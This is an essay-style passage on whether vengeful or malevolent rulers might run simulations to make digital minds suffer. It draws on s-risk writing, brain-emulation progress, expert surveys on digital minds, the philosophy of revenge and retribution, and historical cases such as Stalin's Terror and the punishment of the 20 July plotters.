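# Vengeful regimes and malevolent leaders as likely builders of punishment simulations

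## What punishment simulations are and why rulers are suspected of wanting them

A punishment simulation is a computer process that someone runs to make a mind inside it suffer for a real or imagined offence. The offence may be the mind's own or that of a person the mind represents. No cases are known, and present technology cannot copy a human mind. The idea comes from writing about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. It draws on the history of rulers who tortured their opponents and on the open question in the philosophy of mind of whether a computer could have experiences. Writers on the subject use "digital mind" to mean a mind that runs on a computer and may be able to have experiences.

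Rulers are suspected of wanting punishment simulations because a few have had both great power and a wish to see their enemies in pain. Death could at least end their prisoners' suffering. If a ruler held a person in software, the ruler could restart that person or run many copies, and so would no longer be restricted by the limits of a human body.

### Three possible targets

A ruler who wanted to punish someone in this way could use a copy of the person, a reconstruction, or a stand-in. These options differ greatly in what they require of the technology.

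A punishment simulation that copies a particular person is the most demanding kind. It requires whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for copying a person's brain into software that works as the brain did. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. In their narrow sense, a simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because the same causes operate inside it, down to some chosen level of biological detail. ("Punishment simulation" uses the word in its wider everyday sense, which covers both.) The copying procedure they describe starts with recordings from the living brain. Technicians later fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image the slices one after another, which destroys the brain. A regime could therefore copy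 only a person whose brain it held, or whose brain somebody had preserved in time, and the original person would be dead before the copy's punishment began.

A ruler could use records such as letters, recordings and police files to order a reconstruction of an enemy who fled abroad or died decades ago. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model will write in the diarist's manner and express the diarist's views. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer, whereas an emulation would draw on the memory itself or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different minds would fit the same diary. Better AI could make fuller use of the records, but it could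 not recover information they never held. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, mention "more or less accurate replicas" of the dead as something that might benefit them, but the same replicas would also serve someone who wanted to harm the dead.

A stand-in need not resemble the enemy it represents. A ruler could order a new mind to represent one enemy, or a whole class of enemies, as an effigy does. Its makers might give it the enemy's name and a false memory of treason, but they wouldn't have to. It is doubtful that a stand-in, or even an exact copy, could satisfy a grievance against the original, and this doubt matters a good deal to the overall argument.

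Whether a simulation suffers is a separate question from how closely it resembles the person it is based on. A crude reconstruction might suffer badly, and a program that imitated the person perfectly might feel nothing.

### Depictions in which nobody suffers

In July 2025 US President Donald Trump shared an AI-generated video in which FBI agents arrest former president Barack Obama in the Oval Office. The Express Tribune's *Trump shares AI video showing Obama arrest* (2025) describes later scenes of Obama in a prison jumpsuit, set to a disco song. A fact check by the German broadcaster DW noted that the clip carried the watermark of the TikTok account it came from. The figures in such a video feel nothing. Sharing it may reflect a taste for a rival's humiliation, but the images alone satisfy that taste without anyone having to suffer.

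The difference between depicting suffering and causing it lies in the process behind the image, so it is hard to see from outside. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a contented digital mind could permissibly play a character in agony, as human actors do. They make an exception for a sort of method acting in which the actor's mind builds an inner model of the character, and the model suffers while the actor does not. They call the abuse of a mind inside another mind "mind crime". A sufficiently detailed depiction could thus contain a real victim by accident. It still wouldn't be a punishment simulation, which requires that someone runs the process in order to make a mind suffer.

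### Where the suspicion comes from

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, gave the worry about rulers its present form. They describe malevolence, a tendency to disvalue or fail to value the well-being of others, through four correlated traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. They argue that people with strongly malevolent traits often reach power, and that advanced technology might let sadists among them create suffering on an unprecedented scale. They ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with mind uploading (the transfer of a person into software) and AI that does what its owner wants.

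In that passage, the dictator uses uploading to become immortal and rule forever, with nobody left to keep any sadistic tendencies in check. Using it to imprison others is a short further step, since a technology that could preserve the ruler could also preserve the ruler's enemies. Althaus and Baumann call specific scenarios necessarily speculative, and they rate the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war or a global totalitarian regime, as fairly weak.

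Bostrom and Shulman, who began drafting their propositions in the same year, point out that people could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or murder digital minds invisibly inside a computer. They suggest protecting these minds with something like the services that protect children from abuse. They also warn that better tools for coordination could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow. They offer all of this very tentatively, as propositions for discussion.

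Althaus and other co-authors later moved the emphasis from personality to ideology. A believer who takes no pleasure in pain may still hold that a large class of enemies deserves extreme or unending suffering, a view called fanatical retributivism. Doctrines of hell are the obvious model. This emphasis considerably widens the range of rulers under suspicion, since it includes those who are sincere believers but not sadists. It also leaves out some notorious killers, because a conqueror who merely wants territory has no reason to keep the defeated in torment.

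### The argument in five premises

Together, these writings suggest an argument with five premises. Here, "advanced AI" means AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers at least as well as people can.

1. Some rulers want their enemies to suffer for the sake of the suffering itself.
2. One of these rulers gains control of advanced AI.
3. It is possible to make simulated people, and they can suffer.
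4. The ruler's wish extends to simulated people.
5. Nothing stops the ruler from acting on it.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true, so its probability is the product of each premise's probability given the ones before it. If each of those probabilities were 50 percent, to take an illustrative figure, the conclusion would have about a 3 percent chance of being true (0.5⁵). An argument can therefore be worrying at every step and still describe an unlikely event, but modest changes in the probabilities of several premises at once would change the result.

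The phrase "given the ones before it" matters most for premise 3. The technology for making simulated people seems remote if human neuroscientists have to develop it alone, but a ruler who already commanded advanced AI could have the AI develop it.

### What it would take for a simulated person to suffer

Premise 3 is true only if computers can have experiences, the particular program has them, and some of them feel bad. A mind that saw and thought but never found anything unpleasant could not be tormented in the ordinary sense.

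Bostrom and Shulman hold that experience depends on the right computational structure and not on any particular material, so a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. In the best-known argument for this view, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person goes on thinking, talking and reporting feelings as before. If experience depended on living tissue, it would have to fade or disappear during the replacement while everything the person thought and said stayed the same, which defenders of the argument find hard to believe. Opponents reply that experience may need a biological basis, and that carrying out the right computation may not be enough. Philosophers remain split. In a 2020 poll of specialists in the philosophy of mind, the view that consciousness depends on function drew the largest group,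 but only 36 percent leaned towards it.

The replacement argument concerns a system that keeps the whole functional organisation of a brain. An emulation would do this by definition but a language model does not, so the argument is stronger for emulations.

If an emulation runs the same causal processes as a brain, it also runs the processes behind pain. The makers of a newly designed mind would have to build in something that hurts, and then find out whether they had succeeded. Bostrom and Shulman show why finding out is difficult. Take a program that learns by reward and penalty, give it a virtual body with damage sensors, and attach a penalty to those sensors. It would learn to avoid injury, shield a damaged limb and seek out virtual painkillers, and so would meet the behavioural tests that biologists use for pain in animals. Bostrom and Shulman take this seriously as evidence, but they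 grant that such a program might pass every test while lacking the inner features that matter. A machine's screams would therefore give a jailer little proof that it was in pain.

If digital minds can suffer, the amount of suffering could grow very fast. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a program running at double speed has the same experience in half the time. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin observe that a digital mind might live many lifetimes in a few hours. On those assumptions, a thousand copies of one prisoner running at a thousand times human speed would together experience a million years of imprisonment every calendar year. Because of this scale, even one vindictive ruler could pose an s-risk.

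### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody is close to copying a person. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, and no research team has recorded that share of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have recorded only about half at once. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre. They have identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully checked the tracing of 104.

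Costs have still fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of reconstructing a neuron at about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, compared with an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or about $86 billion per brain. A large state could pay that for one prisoner's wiring diagram, but it would have to pay again for each additional prisoner.

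A wiring diagram also falls short of an emulation. On September 3, 2026, Google and the HHMI Janelia research campus published a map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and a human brain has roughly half a million times as many. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, and one Reddit user wondered whether people were torturing the fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long its signals take or how the individual neurons behave electrically. Programmers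 fill these gaps with guesses or with values fitted to make the model work. One popular demonstration had learned a single music track and could not cope with others, as its creator admitted.

An earlier episode shows how easily such claims can exceed the evidence. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, recounts that Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded the animal. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly described a work in progress. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

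The State of Brain Emulation Report's summary estimates that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that it will likely take a few decades. Money and microscopes alone will not be enough, because researchers cannot record every neuron in a living human brain and may never be able to. They would have to infer how its cells behave from their structure, which they do not yet know how to do.

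### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) collected forecasts in February and March 2025 from 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system that has subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. This is close to what premise 3 requires.

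The median participant gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will create them at some point. The median chance of their existing by a given year was 20 percent for 2030, 40 percent for 2040, 50 percent for 2050 and 65 percent for 2100. Participants also judged different kinds of system, with a result that matters for the choice of target:

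| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-like chips or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |

These numbers deserve caution. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find the subject plausible and important. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers on digital minds but 15 percent among the seven professional forecasters. Seven people are too few to rely on, but forecasting is their profession and the gap is wide. A larger survey that Caviola and Saad cite makes the sampling problem somewhat less worrying, since AI researchers and members of the US public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI with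 subjective experience is as likely as not to exist.

However, if premise 2 holds, premise 3 should be more probable than the raw forecasts suggest, perhaps much more. Premise 2 already supposes that civilisation has survived and that a ruler commands human-level AI. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from ever making a digital mind, and some expected human-level AI to make digital minds far easier to create. But if the sceptics are right about biology, no amount of AI research can make a computer conscious.

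About a fifth of the participants who answered the question feared that digital minds would fare badly, but for reasons other than punishment. The reasons Caviola and Saad report include exploitation, designs that neglect welfare, painful training and dull work. Most of these harms arise because people fail to notice, or to care, that a system can feel. By contrast, a ruler who sets out to punish an enemy's likeness has to believe that it can suffer.

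That conviction would be hardest to form early on. If machine-learning systems produce the first digital minds, a ruler could have stand-ins and rough reconstructions well before anyone could copy a prisoner's brain, and these early minds are the ones whose capacity to suffer is most in doubt.

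## Revenge, retribution, deterrence and cruelty

Premise 1 is that some rulers want their enemies to suffer for its own sake. A ruler's record of torture does not prove this motive, because torture serves many purposes. A ruler who flogs one rebel only to frighten the others would gain nothing from a punishment simulation that nobody knew about. Judging premise 1 therefore requires separating rulers' motives for hurting people.

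### Six motives for hurting an enemy

Revenge means harming someone because of a wrong done to oneself or one's group. *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment* (Rosebury, 2009) notes that some philosophers use the word only for excessive retaliation, and others only for retaliation that is cold-blooded or malicious. Rosebury's own definition covers all these cases, as long as the avenger acts out of resentment at an injury. In Levy's *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism*, the wrong need only be perceived, so a ruler who takes a joke for treason can be sincerely vengeful.

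Retribution means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, whether or not any good comes of it. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) separates it from every useful purpose. A judge must sentence a rapist who can no longer reoffend because of an illness. The judge could let him live at ease on a tropical island, provided he regularly visits a prison to pose for videos in prison clothes. The videos would convince the public that he was serving hard time, which would deter others. Anyone who still thinks the judge should treat him more harshly has a retributive reason for thinking so.

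Deterrence means punishing someone so that they or others will not offend in future. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that, apart from reforming offenders and compensating victims, the only reason to inflict real punishment is to produce the appearance of it. He called any pain beyond what these aims require "misery run to waste". If hanging a man in effigy frightened the public just as well, nobody should hang the man. By the same reasoning, a ruler who wanted only to deter rebels could fake a video of a prisoner's torment.

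Interrogators hurt prisoners to extract information or confessions. Information is useful only if it is true, but a regime preparing a show trial may accept a confession it knows to be false.

Sadism is the tendency to enjoy making others suffer or watching them suffer. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits, cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering. If so, a sadistic ruler who knew that a video of suffering was fake would find it a poor substitute for real suffering.

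Someone who acts from spite accepts being worse off in order to harm someone else. *What is malevolence?* discusses a survey item about whether people would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. A spiteful person doesn't have to enjoy the harm, as a sadist does, or have a wrong to avenge.

### How revenge differs from retribution

Revenge and retribution are the hardest of these motives to tell apart. The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew five distinctions between them in 1981, which Levy quotes in full. Retribution is done for a wrong, while revenge may be done for a mere slight. The seriousness of the wrong limits retribution, but revenge need have no limit. Revenge is personal, a response to something done to the avenger, their father or their group, whereas a person can exact retribution on behalf of a stranger. An avenger takes pleasure in the offender's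 suffering, while someone exacting retribution may feel nothing in particular or take pleasure in justice being done. Finally, retribution commits the punisher to general principles that call for punishment in similar cases, while an avenger may repay one injury and overlook a similar one.

This last difference can be used as a rough test of a ruler's claim to be doing justice. The claim is hard to believe if the ruler's friends commit the same offence and go unpunished.

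Rosebury disputes the point about pleasure. He argues that a mother whose child has been murdered may kill the murderer simply because she cannot bear that he is still alive. She may not care what he feels and may take no pleasure in killing him. The example is convincing, and if Rosebury is right, a person can be thoroughly vengeful without wanting anyone to suffer.

Levy objects more broadly that Nozick's distinctions do not show that states punish from any motive other than vengeance, since a state acts as the victim's avenging agent and also regards a crime as an injury to itself. He is writing about ordinary criminal courts, but a dictator who identifies with the state can merge the two motives far more completely by treating a personal insult as a crime against the nation.

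In *Punishment and Revenge*, the philosopher Lester Hunt points out that people speak of punishment only where the punisher has authority over the other person. When a government executes one of its own subjects, for example, that counts as punishment, but killing a foreign enemy does not. Since rulers have authority over their subjects, they can call almost any act of revenge against them a punishment. Hunt also describes how a passing desire for revenge can become a lasting trait. People who keep feeling vengeful look for views that would justify the feeling, and may come to hold the principle that wrongs to oneself justify getting even. One basis he suggests for this principle is the belief that one must always appear invulnerable, which a dictator would easily adopt.

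### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the motives:

- Secrecy: would the ruler still punish if nobody else would ever know?
- Victory: would the ruler still punish once the enemy had lost and posed no threat?
- Ignorance: would the ruler still punish if the victim could not know why?
- Quick death: would a quick and painless death serve the ruler's purpose as well?

Deterrence fails the secrecy test, because nobody can take warning from a punishment they never hear of. Revenge usually passes, but not always. In Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, anger is an impulse to "a conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous slight". A ruler humiliated in public by an enemy may want the public to see the humiliation avenged, and would get little from avenging it in secret.

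The victory test removes self-protection and most of the need for information, but not retribution. Immanuel Kant insisted that a community about to dissolve itself must first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though there would soon be no society left to protect. Revenge is less durable. Aristotle observes that people grow calm as time passes, when the offender humbles himself, or when he has already suffered more than they would have inflicted. Aristotle also thinks that nobody can fear a person and be angry with him at the same time. If that is right, a ruler may become more vengeful just after winning, when there is nothing left to fear.

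The classic case for the ignorance test is Odysseus, who blinds the Cyclops, escapes to his ship and then shouts back his own name. Aristotle takes this to mean that Odysseus would not have considered himself avenged unless the Cyclops knew who had blinded him and why. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, agrees that resentment is not fully satisfied until the offender grieves for the particular wrong he did. A stand-in with no memory of an offence would therefore be useless to a strict avenger, which is one reason its makers might give it a false memory of one.

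Retributivists disagree about whether the person punished must understand the punishment. One common view is that wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer. Another is that punishment conveys condemnation, so it is pointless if the person cannot understand it. *Nozick's Revenge* (2009) says Nozick was among the few retributivists to insist that it matters how offenders understand their punishment.

The quick-death test matters most for simulations, since killing a prisoner doesn't require one. Aristotle uses the test to separate anger from hatred. He says an angry man wants the offender to feel pain, while a man who hates wants the other to cease to exist and does not mind whether he feels anything. According to Rosebury, Thomas Hobbes argued that revenge cannot aim at death, because the avenger wants an acknowledgement that the dead cannot give.

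People differ on whether they want a wrongdoer to keep suffering or to cease to exist. Michelle Knight, whom Ariel Castro held captive and tortured for eleven years in Cleveland, told him at his sentencing in 2013 that he would face hell for eternity. "The death penalty would be the easy way out," she said. Rosebury, by contrast, writes that his first reaction to a man who had raped and murdered a woman and drowned her three children was to want him obliterated from the universe. A ruler who reacted as Rosebury did would order an execution and have no reason to build a punishment simulation.

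| Motive | Would the ruler punish in secret? | After victory? | If the victim could not know why? | Would a quick death serve as well? | Is this motive alone a reason to run a hidden punishment simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Usually, unless the ruler needs witnesses | Yes, until the anger fades | No | Not if the ruler wants the enemy to feel it | Yes, if the ruler accepts the simulated person as the offender |
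| Retribution | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the enemy deserves death | Only if the ruler thinks the enemy deserves prolonged suffering |
| Deterrence | No | Only to warn others | Yes, if the public knows | Yes, if it frightens people as much | No |
| Information or confession | Yes for information; a confession may need an audience | Only while the enemy has something to give | No, since the victim must know the demand | No | No, but it could be a reason to interrogate copies |
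| Sadism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Only if the harm the ruler wants is suffering |

Interrogation gets a "no" in the last column because its purpose is to get answers rather than to punish. It would still be a serious danger, because interrogators with an emulation of a prisoner could question many copies at once and restart any that broke down. They would lose their reason to continue once they had the answers, or once their AI could read the prisoner's memories directly.

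A ruler's spite matters mainly while the technology is expensive. Even at the brain-mapping prices projected for 2030, a ruler who paid to torment one dead rival would have to be extremely spiteful. If the cost fell far enough, a ruler would need hardly any spite to do it.

### A prisoner whom everyone believes dead

A hypothetical ruler has won a civil war and captured the rival who led the other side and once mocked the ruler on television. Officials have announced that the rival drowned while fleeing, and everyone believes them. In fact the rival is in a cell run entirely by machines, with no guards to impress or frighten, and the machines cause severe pain every day.

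The ruler cannot be punishing the rival to deter anyone, because nobody else will ever know about it. The war is over, the rival's army has disbanded, and interrogators learned everything of value months ago, so the motive cannot be self-protection or a need for information either. The remaining motives are revenge, retribution, sadism and spite.

Now suppose an injury destroys the rival's memory. The rival still feels pain but does not recognise the ruler, remembers nothing of the war and cannot understand an explanation. A ruler who lost interest at this point was probably after revenge. One who carried on might be a sadist, or might believe that the rival deserves to suffer whether or not the rival understands why. We could tell these two apart if the ruler then learned that the rival was innocent of every supposed offence. A ruler who thought the suffering was deserved would no longer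 have a reason to continue, but a sadist would, because sadism does not depend on an offence.

Finally, a doctor offers to end the rival's life with a painless injection. A ruler who accepts wanted the rival gone, but one who refuses wants the suffering to continue and so has a motive to order a copy of the rival before the rival dies of old age.

### Fanatical retributivism

Retributive justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, forbids punishing the innocent or punishing the guilty out of proportion to what they did. Most people who want wrongdoers to suffer have in mind a fairly small number of serious offenders and a punishment that ends. Fanatical retributivism removes both limits and condemns a large class of enemies to extreme or unending suffering.

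An ideology that treats disagreement or membership of a group as a grave wrong removes the limit on who deserves punishment. A court has to find out who committed a murder before it can punish them, but a fanatic who believes that all unbelievers or all members of a hostile class are guilty can condemn millions of people without asking what any of them did.

The limit on how much punishment people deserve can disappear in two ways. Some fanatics regard their enemies as irredeemably evil and think no amount of suffering is enough for them. Others still believe that punishment should be proportionate, but consider the offence so serious that it has no upper limit. In a traditional defence of hell, a sin against an infinitely great God is infinitely serious, so endless punishment is proportionate. A secular fanatic could say something similar about the betrayal of a revolution that was going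 to free all mankind. Most retributivists would reply that nothing a person can do in one lifetime deserves endless suffering.

Aristotle thought that anger is always directed at individuals and fades with time, while hatred can extend to whole classes, such as thieves or informers, and time does not cure it. Fanatical retributivists combine the worst of both, since they condemn whole classes and want them to feel their punishment. Ordinary retribution is more disciplined than revenge because it follows general principles. In a fanatic, that commitment to principle is dangerous because it requires punishing every similar case, whereas someone seeking revenge can stop after one enemy.

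A fanatical retributivist would keep punishing in secret and after victory, and would reject a quick death as too lenient, without enjoying any of it. But someone can believe that people deserve hell without being willing to build one. In both Christianity and Islam, that judgement belongs to God, and most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy, an obstacle that doesn't exist for followers of a secular ideology who claim the right to judge for themselves.

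### Mixed motives and false reports

One objection to the tests is that rulers seldom act from a single motive. A public execution can frighten the crowd, avenge an insult and please a sadist at once. Smith noticed that satisfying resentment tends by itself to correct the offender and set an example to the public. If so, a ruler seeking revenge and one seeking deterrence will often order the same punishment.

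What regimes say about their motives is also unreliable. A ruler who enjoys cruelty will usually call it justice or necessity, and may believe it. Levy suspects that many retributivists are in denial about their own vengefulness. But a ruler who wants people to be afraid has good reason to seem more sadistic than he is. Aristotle told orators that when people dispute whether someone acted from anger or hatred, they may attribute the act to whichever they prefer, and propagandists and hostile biographers can do the same.

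The tests are still useful when applied to what a regime did, and real events sometimes come close to the conditions of one of them. Jailers may go on torturing a prisoner after a full confession, hide the torture even from other officials, or have doctors revive the prisoner so that it can continue. Each of these facts makes some explanations less likely, although none reveals what the ruler felt. A secret prison that everyone whispers about may frighten people more than a public one, so only torture that a regime really tried to hide from everyone counts against deterrence. The cruelties that regimes staged for an audience, which are often the best known, are therefore weak evidence for premise 1.

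A ruler who tortures mainly to deter rebellion, but partly for pleasure, might keep torturing even if AI ended the threat of rebellion. Pleasure alone might not be enough reason to staff a human prison and keep it secret, but it might be enough to run a punishment simulation that cost almost nothing.

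## What regimes did to captured opponents

Stalin's secret police, Hitler's courts, the Khmer Rouge and the Assads all tortured captured opponents, and each regime left records or survivors. The people who ordered the torture saw much of it as useful because it produced confessions and names for the next arrests, and frightened everyone else. Premise 1 depends on the torture that those purposes cannot explain.

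### Stalin's Great Terror

Soviet police arrested at least 1.7 million people in the Great Terror of 1937–38 and executed more than 700,000 of them, according to Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017). The largest operation began with Order No. 00447, which Nikolai Yezhov, head of the secret police (the NKVD), issued on 30 July 1937. The order targeted former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), criminals and "other anti-Soviet elements". Orton (2023) describes it in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* as a secret instruction that Stalin soon approved, and Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that Stalin had outlined the plan himself.

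The order set initial quotas, which the Hoover Institution puts at 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. Regional officials then kept asking Moscow for higher quotas, and The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* reports that executions reached five times the original plan. It reports that the NKVD shot 387,000 people under this order alone, a number that later research raised to about 443,000.

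Stalin had never heard of most of the people arrested under his regime's quotas. Quotas are poorly suited to revenge, because officials can fill them with anyone who fits the category. They are closer to what Aristotle called hatred, the desire to be rid of whole classes of people.

When the NKVD wanted a confession, it usually tortured prisoners before shooting them. New World Encyclopedia's *Great Purges* mentions a 1937 Politburo order to apply "means of physical coercion" to the accused. Stalin defended the practice in a telegram of January 1939, which Nikita Khrushchev read out to a party congress in 1956. Stalin also intervened in individual cases. In a 1937 note, he told the NKVD to beat Iosif Unshlikht, an arrested official, for failing to name Polish agents. Althaus and Baumann count Stalin's detailed torture instructions among the signs of his malevolence, together with a report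 that he ordered victims' loved ones to watch. The Unshlikht note shows close personal attention and no pity, but it also shows that Stalin ordered the beating to get names.

The evidence that Stalin enjoyed any of this is mostly hearsay. Alexander Orlov, an NKVD officer who defected, described a Kremlin banquet in December 1936 at which Stalin laughed helplessly while a bodyguard imitated the old Bolshevik Grigory Zinoviev begging for his life, but Orlov was in Spain at the time. Trotsky passed on a remark that Stalin supposedly made in 1923, that nothing is sweeter than to pick an enemy, prepare the blow, take revenge and go to bed, which describes a revenge that comes to an end.

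A better-supported case comes from the historians Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov, who recount that in March 1938 Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, made his predecessor, Genrikh Yagoda, watch other prisoners die and had him beaten before his own execution. Yagoda had already confessed in open court, so the beating served no purpose. This was gratuitous cruelty by a powerful man, though nobody has shown that Stalin asked for it.

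Executioners normally killed prisoners quickly, with a shot to the back of the head. At Butovo, a firing range near Moscow, they shot more than 20,000 people in about fourteen months. Officials told relatives that the prisoner had been sentenced to ten years "without the right of correspondence". For more prominent prisoners, Stalin and his closest colleagues signed 383 lists with some 44,000 names.

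In October 1937, with Georgia's prisons full, Lavrenti Beria, then the party chief there, reported that more than 5,000 prisoners were still under investigation and that cellmates were working out together how to refute the charges. His remedy, according to the Hoover Institution, was a special panel that would condemn people faster. Beria saw the full cells as a backlog, and he and Stalin would have had less reason to hurry if they had valued the prisoners' suffering. Stalin stopped the whole campaign with one telegram in November 1938.

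### The 20 July plotters

Hitler took a much more personal interest in the men who tried to kill him on 20 July 1944. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Hitler survived with minor injuries, and the coup in Berlin collapsed the same night. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg and three other officers within hours. The remaining suspects faced the Gestapo and the People's Court, a political tribunal. Hoffmann (1970) estimates in *Opposition Annihilated* that about 180 people were executed in connection with the plot.

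Hitler decreed hanging, although until then soldiers had usually faced a firing squad. Executioners at Plötzensee prison in Berlin hanged the first eight, including Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, on 8 August, the day the court sentenced them. Hoffmann finds it credible that the executioners had orders to prolong the deaths of at least this group. A hangman can do this by lowering the prisoner carefully so that he suffocates, instead of letting him fall with his full weight, which may break his neck at once.

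TracesOfWar's *Execution of the conspirators of July 20, 1944* disputes this, citing a lack of evidence for a long death struggle. Its main witness is Heinz Sasse, who filmed the hangings and said that death came very soon. Sasse had worked for the regime and had reasons to make the scene sound less terrible. Hoffmann cites official records in which 7 to 20 seconds passed between a prisoner's entry and the execution, but these times end at the hanging and don't show how long the man then took to die. An order for slow deaths is plausible but unproven.

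Popular accounts that the plotters were hanged from meat hooks with piano wire are probably wrong in some details. A prison employee remembered short, thin cords. The hooks were real, but the Plötzensee Memorial Center dates their installation to late 1942, when executioners first used them on members of the Red Orchestra, another resistance group. TracesOfWar suggests that the meat hook story comes from a remark by Hitler's valet, Heinz Linge, that Hitler wanted to see the men "hanging like slaughtered cattle". If Linge remembered correctly, the remark matters more to premise 1 than the equipment does, because it is about what Hitler wanted.

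The most quoted evidence of Hitler's sadism is the film of the hangings. Althaus and Baumann quote Albert Speer, his armaments minister, as saying that "Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over again", a line they take from John Toland's 1976 biography of Hitler. Speer told *Playboy* much the same in June 1971, but his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich* (1970), contains no such claim. In it, he recalls finding a heap of photographs on the map table in Hitler's bunker in August 1944. He picked one up, saw a hanged man and put it down, and an SS leader told him that it was Witzleben. The headquarters cinema showed the film that evening. Speer stayed away, saying he had work to do. He noticed that the audience was mostly lower-ranking SS men and civilians, and he does not say that Hitler was among them.

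Other witnesses contradict the interview. Nicolaus von Below, an adjutant who was almost constantly near Hitler, said that Hitler hardly looked at the photographs, just as he avoided pictures of bombed cities, but Below may have wanted to protect him. Linge said that films and photographs kept Hitler informed about the People's Court, but he may have meant footage of the trial, which cameramen had also filmed. The biographer Ian Kershaw concluded that the witnesses disagree and that it remains unclear whether Hitler saw the film, which has since disappeared. The claim that Hitler watched it repeatedly therefore rests on a man who was not in the room and who left the story out of his own book, so it should not count as evidence for premise 1.

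The claim that Hitler wanted a record of the deaths is better supported. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center, he ordered camera teams to film the men's agony. Hoffmann agrees that the cameras were there for Hitler's benefit, and says the photographs lay in the conference room until at least 18 August, ten days after the first hangings. Some of the interest in the pictures may have come from the people around him. Spartacus Educational's *Hermann Fegelein* repeats a claim that Fegelein, an SS officer at headquarters, often showed them to others.

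The Gestapo had a more ordinary reason for torturing the suspects before their trials, which was to get information. Gestapo men drove metal spikes into the fingers and legs of Fabian von Schlabrendorff, a lawyer and officer who had joined earlier attempts on Hitler's life. They stretched his body and revived him with cold water each time he fainted. The next day he had a heart attack, and when he had partly recovered they began again. When he gave a partial and misleading confession, they accepted it and left him alone for a time, which suggests that they had revived him to continue the interrogation rather than to prolong his pain. The diplomat Adam von Trott was executed eleven days after he was sentenced. The Gestapo had delayed his execution because, it wrote, he was holding back information.

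Hitler also let some enemies die easily. When the investigation reached Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who was too popular to put on trial, two generals offered him poison and a state funeral, and he took the poison. Late in 1944 the executioners returned to the guillotine, which kills faster than hanging. But in March 1945 they hanged Arthur Nebe, a police chief who had joined the plot, because hanging was thought worse and more degrading.

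Speer describes Hitler in those weeks as raging that he would exterminate every conspirator, then calming down and even becoming cheerful. A reminder could make him angry again. In April 1945 investigators found the diary of Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the former head of military intelligence. It enraged Hitler, who seems to have ordered the deaths of Canaris and his associates himself. SS men hanged them on 9 April, within earshot of enemy artillery. No execution could have saved the regime by then, so revenge explains the killings better than deterrence does. Hoffmann adds, however, that many Gestapo men wanted such prisoners dead because they could testify.

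### The Khmer Rouge prison S-21

The Khmer Rouge ran S-21, an interrogation centre in a former school in Phnom Penh, until Vietnamese troops took the city in January 1979. In 2010 a court backed by the United Nations convicted its commandant, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch. The judges found that at least 12,272 S-21 prisoners had died. Most had been members or soldiers of the Khmer Rouge. Duch answered to Son Sen, the defence minister, and later to Nuon Chea, deputy to the party leader, Pol Pot.

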